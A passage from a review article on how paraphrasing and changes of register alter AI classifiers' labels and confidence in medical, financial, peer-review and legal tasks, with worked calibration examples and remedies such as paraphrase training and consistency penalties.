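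*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, compares accuracy instead. It collected 7,356 answers from ten doctors with an average of 12 years' experience and took the majority answer of three doctors on the original case as the correct label. GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases and the doctors on 90.5%. Colourful rewrites lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the originals, but no type of rewrite lowered it by more than 3.6 points.

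Some rewrites may have changed the case itself, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most doctors gave the same answer to both versions. Across all four gender and tone edits, GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points and Qwen lost 13.0, while the doctors gained 0.8. This is good evidence that the models often changed their answers without a medical reason. It doesn't show how consistent doctors are in general, because the cases were chosen for the doctors' consistency.

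In the later study, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and rewriting often made this worse. The concern in the 2025 study was the opposite error, failing to recommend needed care. The later study used mostly different models and a different LLM to write the edits, and its models also differed from one another. On the self-care question, some rewrites led Qwen to make more harmful errors, though it recommended less unnecessary care than several other models. Patients therefore can't predict whether a dramatic message will lead a model to recommend more care or less.

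### Clinical cases in a patient's voice

Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test medical models on exam questions, then use the models for very different work, such as judging how severe a case is. Exam questions also use the clinician's register. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had an LLM retell 1,000 of them in a clinical voice and two patient voices, one focused on money and work and the other on family, tradition and bodily metaphors. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the multiple-choice questions.

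Average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinical voice, 54.6% with the first patient voice and 53.1% with the second. All 12 models did worse on both patient voices, and the larger models lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones. In one dementia case, the clinical version read "no hallucinations", while the patient denied seeing phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease from the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia from the patient's version. Lewy body dementia typically causes visual hallucinations, so the models apparently responded to the mention of phantoms and missed the denial.

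Three physicians checked 300 retellings and found no missing or altered facts. But the patient versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added something medically relevant, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues found that neither difference explained the result. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points even where neither patient version contained more than one relevant addition. In 84 retellings, the LLM copied the entire original case after the patient's story, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice.

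Register may not be the only cause, however. The patient versions were in the first person, and the LLM wrote them at a temperature of 0.90, which makes wording more random than the 0.25 used for the clinical versions. A neutral paraphrase written at 0.90 would have shown how much the temperature mattered.

The researchers also tried the reverse rewrite, in which each model turned the patient's account into a clinical note and answered from the note alone. For the eleven models that could do this reliably, accuracy on the patient versions rose from 54.7% to 58.6%, below the 64.5% they achieved on the clinical voice. Some notes contained invented details, and 34% gave an age in years that the patient had not stated.

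*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 triage cases. The original cases were already in the first person, but with a clinical precision few patients would manage. The researchers told an LLM to reword them in a patient's language without adding or removing anything. A clinician compared all 60 pairs and rejected eight rewrites, four of them because they had softened signs of urgency. The researchers replaced the rejected rewrites before the test.

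| Accuracy, six models | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The patient's wording raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the models answered with a letter and lowered it by 1.9 points when they answered in prose. The letter conditions are not perfectly matched, because the original prompt also required an explanation and a confidence score.

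The prose answers caused the same problem as unreadable labels in other tests. In four of the cases, the only correct answer was "go to the emergency department now". With the patient's wording, two LLM judges scored half of the prose answers to these cases as too low in urgency. But all of those answers were just one level too low, and they typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if a test result was bad or a symptom returned. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, the error rate fell to 21%.

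These results are much better than those of the small open models, but the tasks and rewrites also differed, so the newer models may not explain all of the improvement.

### Company statements

Priest's complaints came from bank customers, but most tests of financial text use statements by or about companies. Company staff write results announcements, and journalists turn these into short news items. Both use technical terms such as "operating profit" (profit before interest and tax) and "guidance" (the company's own forecast). A sentiment classifier labels a sentence positive, negative or neutral. Some trading programs act on that label with little human oversight, so a wrong label can cause a bad trade.

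Leippold and Can Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, had GPT-4o reword financial sentences to mislead FinBERT, a BERT model trained on financial text, and FinGPT, a financial LLM. According to a summary by tommijohnsen, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. If both FinBERT figures cover the same sentences, the model changed its label for between 26% and 32% of them.

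In the summary's example, operating profit "rose 10 percent", to €566 million from €515 million. The reworded sentence gives both amounts but leaves out the percentage, and a model can then change its label from positive to neutral. A reader can still calculate the rise from the two amounts, since 566/515 is 1.099, or about 10% growth.

Ordinary rewording would probably do less damage than Leippold and Can Turetken's white-box attack, which uses access to the model's inner workings to find wording that will fool it. FinBERT had also seen the original sentences in training, so its 97.2% partly reflects memory, an advantage that any paraphrase removes. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate for another attack on models including FinBERT. That figure shows what a determined writer could achieve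 rather than how often ordinary rewording causes errors.

Companies have a motive to keep rewording their disclosures until a classifier gives the label they want, which will usually be positive. Leippold (2023), in *Sentiment spin*, observes that they already adapt disclosures to suit AI readers. A classifier's worst-case performance therefore matters more for company disclosures than for a tenant's letter.

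FinBERT also fails in the opposite way, by keeping its label when the facts change. Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, used an LLM to replace key terms in 317 sentences with their opposites, such as "profit" with "loss" and "revenue" with "cost". FinBERT kept its label for 288 of them, or 91%. For example, it labelled a sentence about a rise in operating profit as positive, and kept that label when "profit" was changed to "cost".

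Cioboata and Bildea count every unchanged label as an error, which is a little strict because rising costs are not always bad news for a growing company. But the error rate is so high that FinBERT probably relies heavily on words like "rose" and "dropped". A rewording test that left those words unchanged could make FinBERT look robust.

Keyword dictionaries, which finance researchers still use widely, have a similar weakness. *Slogans or Stance?* (2026) replaced the substance of 50 passages from Chinese state-company speeches with slogans. The average dictionary score rose from 0.020 to 0.027, even though the passages now had less substance. An LLM's average score correctly fell from 0.749 to 0.623.

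### Why hedged statements have no certain label

Suppose a company writes, "We expect modest growth next year, subject to market conditions." One investor may call this positive because it forecasts growth, another neutral because it promises little, and a third negative because they had hoped for strong growth. A rewriter who drops "modest" and "subject to market conditions" makes the sentence clearly positive but also changes the forecast.

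Hedges also cause problems in sentences from court opinions, but a lawyer can usually determine whether the court overruled an earlier case, while financial sentiment has no comparable test. Investors can also infer from a forecast's tone how confident the managers are, so the wording itself is relevant information.

*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) describes a way to change the tone of earnings calls while keeping the economic message. An LLM scores the original and the rewrite for confidence, sentiment and strength of guidance, and flags invented figures. This method suits studies of how tone affects readers but would not suit an invariance test of a sentiment classifier, because the rewrite is meant to change sentiment. Sentences that report past results, such as a profit figure, are safer for such a test.

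Automatic filters can't fully verify that a rewrite keeps the original meaning. *An Exploratory Evaluation of LLM-Assisted Rewriting of Moderate-Complexity Financial Sentences* (2026) selected rewrites partly by a similarity score and partly by whether FinBERT's label stayed the same, and acknowledges that neither fully checks negations or company names. Using the FinBERT filter to choose sentences for a test of FinBERT would also be circular, because it would discard the rewrites that changed FinBERT's label.

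### Peer reviews of scientific papers

In peer reviews of scientific papers, "significant" often means that a result is unlikely to be due to chance, so a paraphrase that says "important" changes the claim. A classifier that mislabels a review could misrepresent the reviewer's verdict and count against a good paper when editors or conference organisers decide whether to accept it.

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *The Feasibility of Topic-Based Watermarking on Academic Peer Reviews*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to label reviews "accept", "borderline" or "reject". They then used two paraphrase models, PEGASUS and DIPPER, to reword samples of 100 reviews generated by Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many labels in each sample changed. It leaves out reviews with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text.

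| How Llama wrote the reviews | BERT, PEGASUS | BERT, DIPPER | RoBERTa, PEGASUS | RoBERTa, DIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 58 | 54 | 13 | 9 |
| With examples in the prompt | 24 | 14 | 30 | 13 |
| After fine-tuning on reviews | 27 | 20 | 24 | 14 |

PEGASUS changed more labels than DIPPER in all six comparisons, so the choice of paraphraser mattered here, as it did in Priest's complaints. The highest figure, 58 changes, is not far below the 67 expected if BERT had assigned each label at random from three equally likely options.

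The classifiers were already weak on 1,000 reviews written by people, where BERT was right 51.3% of the time and RoBERTa 53.9%. About 763 of those reviews appear to have been borderline, so always answering "borderline" would have been right about 76% of the time. Nemecek and colleagues report no check that the paraphrases kept the reviewer's verdict. Their totals also combine changes in both directions, such as accept to borderline and borderline to accept.

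The changes are more one-sided when an LLM reviews the paper itself. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that LLM reviewers substantially preferred papers rewritten in high-confidence language, and that the rewriting often moved a paper across the acceptance threshold. Some rewrites may have altered the claims, since "our results prove" is a stronger claim than "our results suggest". But a careful human reviewer would be more likely to mark a paper down for an exaggerated claim than to reward it.

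Presentation also affects the scores LLMs give when they grade the quality of reviews. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) found that many of these scores shifted after meaning-preserving rewrites, while scores tied to concrete content tended to remain stable. Most of these results stayed the same when a second LLM did the grading.

### Results across the three fields

Paraphrasing court sentences mostly led classifiers to miss overrulings. Outside law, the preference for confidently worded papers is the clearest effect with a consistent direction. In medicine, the direction varied between studies, and in finance it can't be determined from the accuracy figures.

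The studies below measured different things, so their results cannot be ranked. The test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues comes closest to changing only the register.

| Field and study | Rewrite | Model | Result | Check on meaning | Why not directly comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2025 | Colourful tone | Four LLMs | Self-care advice changed 12.9 points more than on repeat runs | Researchers' own review | Excess over random variation, not a full change rate |
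| Medicine, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026 | Gender and tone | GPT-4o; Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy −3.6; −13.0 points | Doctors' majority answer unchanged | Only cases on which doctors were steady |
| Medicine, Singh and colleagues | Exam case in a patient's voice | 12 open models | Accuracy −9.6 points | Three physicians read 300 retellings | Retellings longer, with added details |
| Medicine, Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Triage case in a patient's words | Six frontier models | Accuracy +2.6 points (letter); −1.9 (prose) | Clinician read all 60 and rejected 8 | LLM judges scored the prose answers |
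| Finance, Leippold and Can Turetken | Wording chosen to mislead | FinBERT; FinGPT | Accuracy −26.2; −20.7 points | Embedding similarity | Deliberate attack, on sentences FinBERT had seen |
| Finance, Cioboata and Bildea | Key term reversed | FinBERT | 91% of labels unchanged | None needed, since the meaning should change | Positive control, where a stable label is usually wrong |
| Peer review, Nemecek and colleagues | General paraphrase | BERT; RoBERTa | 14–58%; 9–30% of labels changed | None reported | Weak classifiers and AI-written reviews |

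## What happens to confidence, and whether it warns of a changed label

A firm that has lawyers check only the labels with low confidence assumes that a classifier's confidence falls when its label becomes unreliable. Rewording a text sometimes lowers both confidence and reliability, but it can also change the label and leave confidence high. The best evidence of this comes from fake-news detectors and programs that check chatbots' answers. Several studies have measured confidence on legal tasks, but hardly any reworded the texts.

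### Where confidence comes from

A fine-tuned classifier's softmax probability takes no extra work to obtain, but it comes from the same network as the label, so a misleading word can affect both.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Azam and colleagues used on court sentences, scores each text several times with random parts of the network switched off. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of turning these scores into a measure of confidence: their average, their variance and a measure called BALD. The average alone can hide disagreement between passes, because four scores of 0.5 have the same average as scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. BALD takes the uncertainty (entropy) of the average and subtracts the average uncertainty of the single passes, which gives 0 for the four scores of 0.5 and about 0.37 for the scattered ones.

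To measure a prompted model's confidence, a tester can use the label word's probability, ask the model how confident it is, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. A tester with access to the model's internal numbers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is right. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared such methods on eight open LLMs and found probes the most reliable, although they need labelled training data. The average probability of all the words in a statement separated true statements from false ones poorly, which makes sense because an unusual wording is improbable even when the statement is true.

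Stated confidence is the easiest kind to obtain, but it is often a poor guide to accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Larger models vary more. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier LLMs for their confidence and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that 11 models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

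A model may also contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one pattern in the models' internal numbers that tracks accuracy and another that tracks stated confidence. The two patterns were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

Even a good confidence score can change with wording. Mahaut and colleagues had an LLM write about eight paraphrases of each factual statement and scored them all with their probes. The score hardly moved for many facts, but for others its standard deviation reached 0.5, which on a scale from 0 to 1 means that roughly half the paraphrases scored near 0 and half near 1. Yet the probes separated true statements from false ones about as well on the paraphrases as on the originals, because the large shifts on individual facts cancelled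 out in the overall figure, as changed labels do in accuracy.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the labels into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that are right:

ECE = the sum over all bins of (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Here nₘ is the number of labels in bin m and n is the total. An invented set of 100 labels shows the calculation:

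| Bin | Labels | Average confidence | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 12 (60%) | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 (70%) | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.055, so confidence and accuracy differ by about five and a half percentage points on average.

Confidence is useful for review only if wrong labels tend to have lower values than right ones, and a low ECE does not guarantee this. The classifier in the table labels 78 of the 100 texts correctly. If it gave every label a confidence of 0.78, its ECE would be 0, but a lawyer could not use the confidence values to tell which 22 labels to check.

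### Four outcomes of a rewrite

Suppose a classifier gives "We now overrule *Harlow v. Dean*" a 0.95 probability of being an overruling, and the firm accepts any label with a confidence above 0.8. A reworded version that still overrules the case can have four outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability of "overruling" | Label and confidence | What happens at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence both hold | 0.93 | Overruling, 0.93 | The firm accepts a correct label |
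| Only confidence moves | 0.62 | Overruling, 0.62 | A lawyer checks it and confirms the label |
| Label changes at low confidence | 0.42 | Not overruling, 0.58 | A lawyer checks it and corrects the label |
| Label changes at high confidence | 0.04 | Not overruling, 0.96 | The firm accepts a wrong label |

If confidence drops but the label stays the same, a lawyer spends some time on review. Review is meant to catch labels that change at low confidence, but if the label changes at high confidence, nobody is prompted to check it. The firm normally has only one version of the sentence, so it can't notice that another wording would have produced a different label. Raising the threshold to 0.95 wouldn't help either, because it would send the correct label at 0.93 to a lawyer and still accept the error at 0.96.

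### Labels that change despite high confidence

How often confident labels change depends heavily on the label and the style. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which classify whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They grouped the answers by original score and counted an answer as unstable if any paraphrase changed its label.

High confidence was a sign of stability only when the models called an answer safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers that they confidently called safe were unstable, compared with 24–83% of ambiguous answers, depending on the model. Of the answers that they confidently called unsafe, 36–75% were unstable, though round figures such as 50% and 75% suggest that this group was small. The same small LLM wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so it may have missed some changes in meaning, and some of the changed labels may have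 been correct.

Confidence gave less protection against unusual styles. Pinneri and Louizos also had the answers rewritten as legalese, Shakespearean English, melodrama and pirate talk. Among answers confidently labelled safe, the share whose label changed rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for the larger LLaMA Guard model and from 0.06% to 18.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. They don't give separate results for legalese. They sorted the answers by the model's confidence before rewriting, so the figures don't show how many of the new labels were also confident.

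*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) examines models' confidence after news articles are rewritten. Three small open LLMs were asked whether articles were real or fake. The rewritten articles came from an earlier benchmark, which gives fake stories the style of CNN or the *New York Times* and real ones the style of a tabloid.

On one collection of 1,500 articles, Llama 3 8B labelled 86.9% of the originals correctly, with an ECE of 0.016. Under the most damaging set of rewrites its accuracy was 37.1%, so at least about half of its labels must have changed. Averaged over four sets of rewrites, accuracy was about 49% and the ECE about 0.34. These averages imply a mean confidence of at most 0.82 on the rewritten articles, compared with about 0.87 on the originals. The paper says the models remained as confident as before, which is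 slightly too strong for Llama. But a fall of a few points in confidence gives very little warning of a 38-point fall in accuracy.

The tone of a rewrite mattered more than rewriting itself. GPT-3.5 also rewrote articles in an objective, neutral, sensational or emotional tone. Across all models and collections, the objective and neutral versions changed the ECE by between −0.03 and +0.10, while the sensational and emotional ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40. Because the same LLM wrote all four versions, the neutral ones are a reasonable control. However, a sensational rewrite might exaggerate the facts, and GPT-3.5's sensational prose may be unusually uniform. Singh, Goyal and Sharma note that they have not checked whether the same rewrites would disrupt an unrelated task, such as topic classification.

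### Reviews that an LLM has smoothed out

Rewording can also make a classifier more accurate. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, had two small LLMs paraphrase 5,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, with instructions to preserve the sentiment and key points. Shroff then labelled the originals and the paraphrases with two classifiers: VADER, which adds up scores from a word list, and a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on tweets.

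| Text | VADER accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 70.1% | 82.2% | 0.056 |
| Paraphrases by Qwen3.5-4B | 73.4% | 88.0% | 0.045 |
| Paraphrases by Gemma4-E4B | 68.4% | 86.0% | 0.029 |

Between 11.5% and 17.7% of the labels changed, depending on the classifier and paraphraser. Shroff suggests that RoBERTa gained because the paraphrases removed the reviewers' quirks and were closer to the short texts it was trained on.

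For RoBERTa and Qwen, 573 labels changed. Shroff describes 291 of these as net improvements and 282 as net losses, and calls the changes nearly symmetric. This can't be right, because 291 corrections and 282 new errors would add only 9 correct labels, or 0.2 percentage points. The reported gain of 5.8 points is about 291 labels, so 291 must be the number of corrections minus the number of new errors, and 282 is what remains when 291 is subtracted from 573.

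If every changed label was either a correction or a new error, there were 432 corrections and 141 new errors, since 432 + 141 = 573 and 432 − 141 = 291. RoBERTa could also answer "neutral", which was always wrong here, so some labels may have changed from one wrong answer to another. In that case there were fewer corrections and fewer new errors, but still at least 291 corrections. Either way, paraphrasing corrected at least three labels for each one it made wrong.

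Despite its title, Shroff's paper doesn't report RoBERTa's average confidence on the paraphrases. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the expected calibration error (ECE), so it was between 0.77 and 0.88 on the originals and between 0.84 and 0.93 on Qwen's paraphrases. It probably rose, but the ranges overlap, so this isn't certain.

Even a clear rise would not show that RoBERTa had become better at classifying reviews. To preserve the sentiment of a rambling review, Qwen first had to identify it. If Qwen then wrote a plain complaint, RoBERTa only had to recognise a complaint, so the correct label depended partly on Qwen. If Qwen had misidentified the sentiment, the paraphrase would have been just as fluent and RoBERTa probably just as confident.

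### Deciding only above a threshold

Accepting confident labels and passing the rest to a person is called selective prediction. Its two main measures are

coverage = (number of labels accepted) / (total number of texts)

and

risk = (number of accepted labels that are wrong) / (number of labels accepted).

Raising the confidence threshold for accepting a label normally lowers both the share of labels accepted and the error rate among them. Shroff tried a threshold of 0.6 on the original reviews. RoBERTa's confidence was below it for 14% of them, and only 41.3% of those labels were right. On the other 86%, accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 82.2% overall. But these figures imply that 54% of RoBERTa's errors were above the threshold, so a person checking only the labels below it would have missed them. Shroff also chose and tested the threshold on the same reviews, and did not test it on the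 paraphrases.

A threshold chosen on one register can fail in two ways on another. In this invented example, a firm sets a threshold of 0.8 on judicial sentences and then applies it to plain ones:

| 1,000 sentences | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Sent to a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial | 850 | 17 (2%) | 150 |
| Plain, confidence falls with accuracy | 500 | 10 (2%) | 500 |
| Plain, confidence stays high | 850 | 170 (20%) | 150 |

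If confidence falls with accuracy, the lawyers' workload more than triples, and the firm will soon notice. If confidence stays high, the workload stays the same but errors increase tenfold, and nobody will find out until someone checks the accepted labels.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Ovadia and colleagues in which calibration deteriorated on unfamiliar data even where accuracy partly held up. Thresholds can also be unreliable even when the wording doesn't change. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that for some models, an entropy threshold did not reliably select the questions to leave unanswered.

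Conformal prediction is a more formal way to set the threshold. The classifier returns a set of labels instead of one, and more ambiguous texts get larger sets. The tester uses labelled examples to choose a threshold so that the set will contain the right label for a target share of new texts, such as 90%. This guarantee assumes that the new texts come from the same source as the examples, and rewording can break that assumption.

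Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, set thresholds on multiple-choice questions and applied them to versions that an LLM had reworded. In one of the worse cases, with the model Phi-3-small, the share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell from 90.3% to 84.5%. The share was 90.1% when the researchers also set the threshold on reworded questions, so the drop came from the mismatch between original and reworded questions, not from the rewording itself. Several other methods lost only one to three points. The study used ordinary paraphrases of exam-style questions, but a change from judicial to lay language could well cause a larger mismatch.

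### Confidence on legal tasks

In law, Azam and colleagues reported Brier scores for paraphrased court sentences, a rare test of both rewording and confidence. The five legal studies below show how far one can trust a model's confidence on legal text in its original wording, but none compared a model's confidence on two wordings of the same text.

Santosh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned five BERT-type models to predict which human rights violations a claimant would allege or the European Court of Human Rights would find. All three confidence measures based on dropout were better than the softmax probability at giving wrong predictions lower confidence than right ones. The largest model was among the more accurate but was overconfident on the two harder versions of the task. Models whose pretraining included the court's own documents also tended to be more overconfident than one pretrained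 on American and Indian law. Santosh and colleagues suggest that these models had learned misleading patterns from the court's documents. If so, confidence could depend on phrases that rewriting might remove or add, but the study didn't test this.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested much newer models on cases from the same court. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimated the probability of a violation in 200 cases, half of which had one. Their ECEs were 0.158 and 0.205. The models also scored each paragraph of the facts separately, and Saka combined these scores using several formulas that firms have proposed for weighing evidence. This "uncertainty fusion" did not improve the predictions, and it raised the ECE to about 0.46 for both models.

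One of the formulas starts from the odds of a violation in the training cases, which were about 8.8 to 1. It then multiplies them by a factor for each paragraph:

factor = (odds from the paragraph's score) / 8.8.

A paragraph with a score of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.3, so its factor is 0.27. The score points to a violation, but because the factor is below 1, the formula counts the paragraph as evidence against one. In one case, Claude gave nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97 and put the overall probability at 0.70. The formula combined the nine scores into a probability of 0.12, although the court found a violation. Saka attributes the poor calibration to a pull towards the more common outcome, but in this case the pull was away from it.

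The formula's result would also change after an edit that changes no words. If someone split a paragraph in two and the model gave each half a score of 0.70, the formula would multiply the odds by 0.27 twice.

Saka argues that fusion is still useful for identifying which cases need a lawyer. After removing the worst formula, Saka found that fusion raised the share of Claude's errors sent for review from 69% to 87%. But this was mainly because it decided fewer cases, 22% instead of 51%. Unreviewed wrong decisions made up 4.7% of all cases with fusion and 7.3% without it. Of the cases decided, therefore, about 22% were wrong with fusion and 14% without.

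A tuned version, which used word counts instead of an LLM, did better on 1,000 cases, deciding 14% of them with 96.8% accuracy. But always answering "violation" would have been right in 89.8% of the cases. For the rarer "no violation" cases, errors exceeded the promised limit in 46% of trials.

The probability of a label word can also be a poor signal of error. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) asked ten open LLMs whether contracts supported, contradicted or did not mention certain statements. They tested whether the models gave label words lower probabilities when the labels were wrong. Only the two smallest Gemma models did so consistently for all three kinds of statement. The most accurate model, Gemma-4 26B, was right 81.2% of the time but showed no consistent difference for any kind. This may be because most of the models wrote an explanation before the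 label, so the label may already have been almost certain, even if the explanation was wrong. The researchers varied the temperature, which hardly affected accuracy, but did not vary the wording of the contracts.

Stated confidence did no better in a test of Indian contract law. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave each of three chatbots 60 cases and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 6.7% of the cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. The prompt told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

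Decision models such as Jev, which Priest used for graded decisions on complaints, return a probability for each option instead of text. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested four decision models and six ordinary LLMs on CaseHOLD, where a model picks the correct summary of a court's ruling. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct summary with a wrong one and made "none of these" the right answer. The LLMs still picked a summary in 38–86% of these questions, and the decision models in 30–61%.

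Jev was the most cautious, but it also chose "none of these" for 26% of the questions that had a correct summary. A user can adjust this balance, because all four decision models tended to give "none of these" a higher probability when it was correct. Demir did not reword the passages, but cites an evaluation in which the calibration of decision models changed with the wording of the question. A threshold that works for one lawyer's phrasing may therefore be too lax for another's.

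## Ways to make decisions steadier

If confidence is a poor predictor of label changes, a firm can try to prevent them. It can retrain the classifier, rewrite the input, combine several answers, change the instructions or collect the facts differently. The evidence for these remedies is uneven, and some can make a classifier less sensitive to the facts as well as to the wording.

### Training on paraphrases

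In paraphrase training, a developer rewords each training example, keeps its label and fine-tunes the classifier on both versions. The plain version of *Harlow* would then be a training example of an overruling that doesn't use the word "overrule". The developer does the rewording once, so later decisions take no more computation than before. But the method requires labelled examples and access to the model's weights, and companies often don't release the weights of their commercial models.

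In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small decision models to grade eye diseases from patient notes. A program chose the clinical findings and computed the grade from them, and an LLM then wrote a note describing the findings. The researchers kept a note only if another LLM call could recover exactly the same findings from it. They also paraphrased the notes without changing the grades, and trained the models to answer consistently across the paraphrases. The models were 10.4 to 23.0 percentage points more accurate at this grading than Jev and a much larger LLM. But they had also trained on tens of thousands of questions about the same grading rules, so their lead doesn't show how much the paraphrases contributed.

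Eye grading suits this method unusually well because a short list of findings determines the grade, and a program can check that list. No one can check a paraphrased sentence from a court document as strictly. The notes were also synthetic, and real doctors' notes may be harder.

Evidence from the legal domain is limited. *PL-CA* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to reword case facts for training while keeping the charges, sentences and amounts unchanged, but the prompt asked for alternative legal terminology, so the variants stayed in a legal register. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) found that extra synthetic examples lowered a model's accuracy from 0.821 to 0.798, and recommends them only as a last resort. But those examples were meant to correct a shortage of certain labels, so the result is only weak evidence about paraphrases.

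### Adding a consistency penalty

A developer can also penalise the classifier directly for treating two wordings differently:

loss = task loss + λ × D(p(x), p(r(x))).

Here p(x) and p(r(x)) are the probabilities for the original and the rewrite, D measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) tests a penalty of this kind for differently worded prompts, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence as D:

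JS(p, q) = ½ × KL(p, m) + ½ × KL(q, m).

In this formula, m is the average of p and q, and KL(p, m) is the sum of pₖ × ln(pₖ/mₖ) over all labels k.

Suppose a classifier gives the original *Harlow* sentence a 0.95 probability of being an overruling and the plain version 0.55. The divergence is 0.119, and the task loss on the original, −ln(0.95), is 0.051. With λ = 1, the divergence makes up most of the total loss of 0.170, so training will mainly push the two probabilities together. The divergence is zero whenever the probabilities match, even if both predictions are wrong.

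A classifier can avoid the consistency penalty by giving every text the same answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report an example in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They trained MedGemma-4B, a medical model that accepts images, on pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. With the consistency loss alone, the model answered "Yes" to every question.

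The researchers then added a loss for wrong answers to either wording and trained on 500 pairs, adjusting about 0.1% as many parameters as the full model contains. After training, rewording the question changed the answer in 7 of 158 cases (4.4%), down from 23 (14.6%), while the number of correct answers fell only slightly, from 133 to 130. On X-rays from another collection, the change rate fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%. Because the added loss also trains the model on both wordings, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The researchers also reworded only the question and not the X-ray, which is closer to rewording an instruction than to rewording a case.

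A consistency penalty may be useless if the paraphrases are crude. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) created variants by swapping, deleting and repeating words. With the penalty, consistency barely changed on one dataset (89.4% to 89.0%) and fell from 66.5% to 58.8% on another. The original training method already grouped examples with the same label, which may have left little for the penalty to add.

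### How paraphrase training can hide real changes

A wrong paraphrase can do more harm in training than in testing. If a tester accepts "the landlord may return the deposit" as a paraphrase of "the landlord shall return the deposit", one test result is misleading. But a classifier trained on that pair learns to treat a duty and a permission alike, and may do the same in other clauses.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) records medical concepts that LLMs dropped or added while rephrasing notes. To guard against such errors, *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) gives the LLM a list of words to keep and, in some of its tests, discards rewrites that have lost a term that defines the label. For the overruling task, such a list would probably include "overrule", so the classifier would never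 receive an overruling worded without it.

Training on paraphrases that mostly preserve meaning can also make a classifier less responsive to changes in meaning. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They then used a program to search for synonym swaps that wrongly changed BERT's prediction and antonym swaps that wrongly left it unchanged.

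| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeeded | Antonym attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
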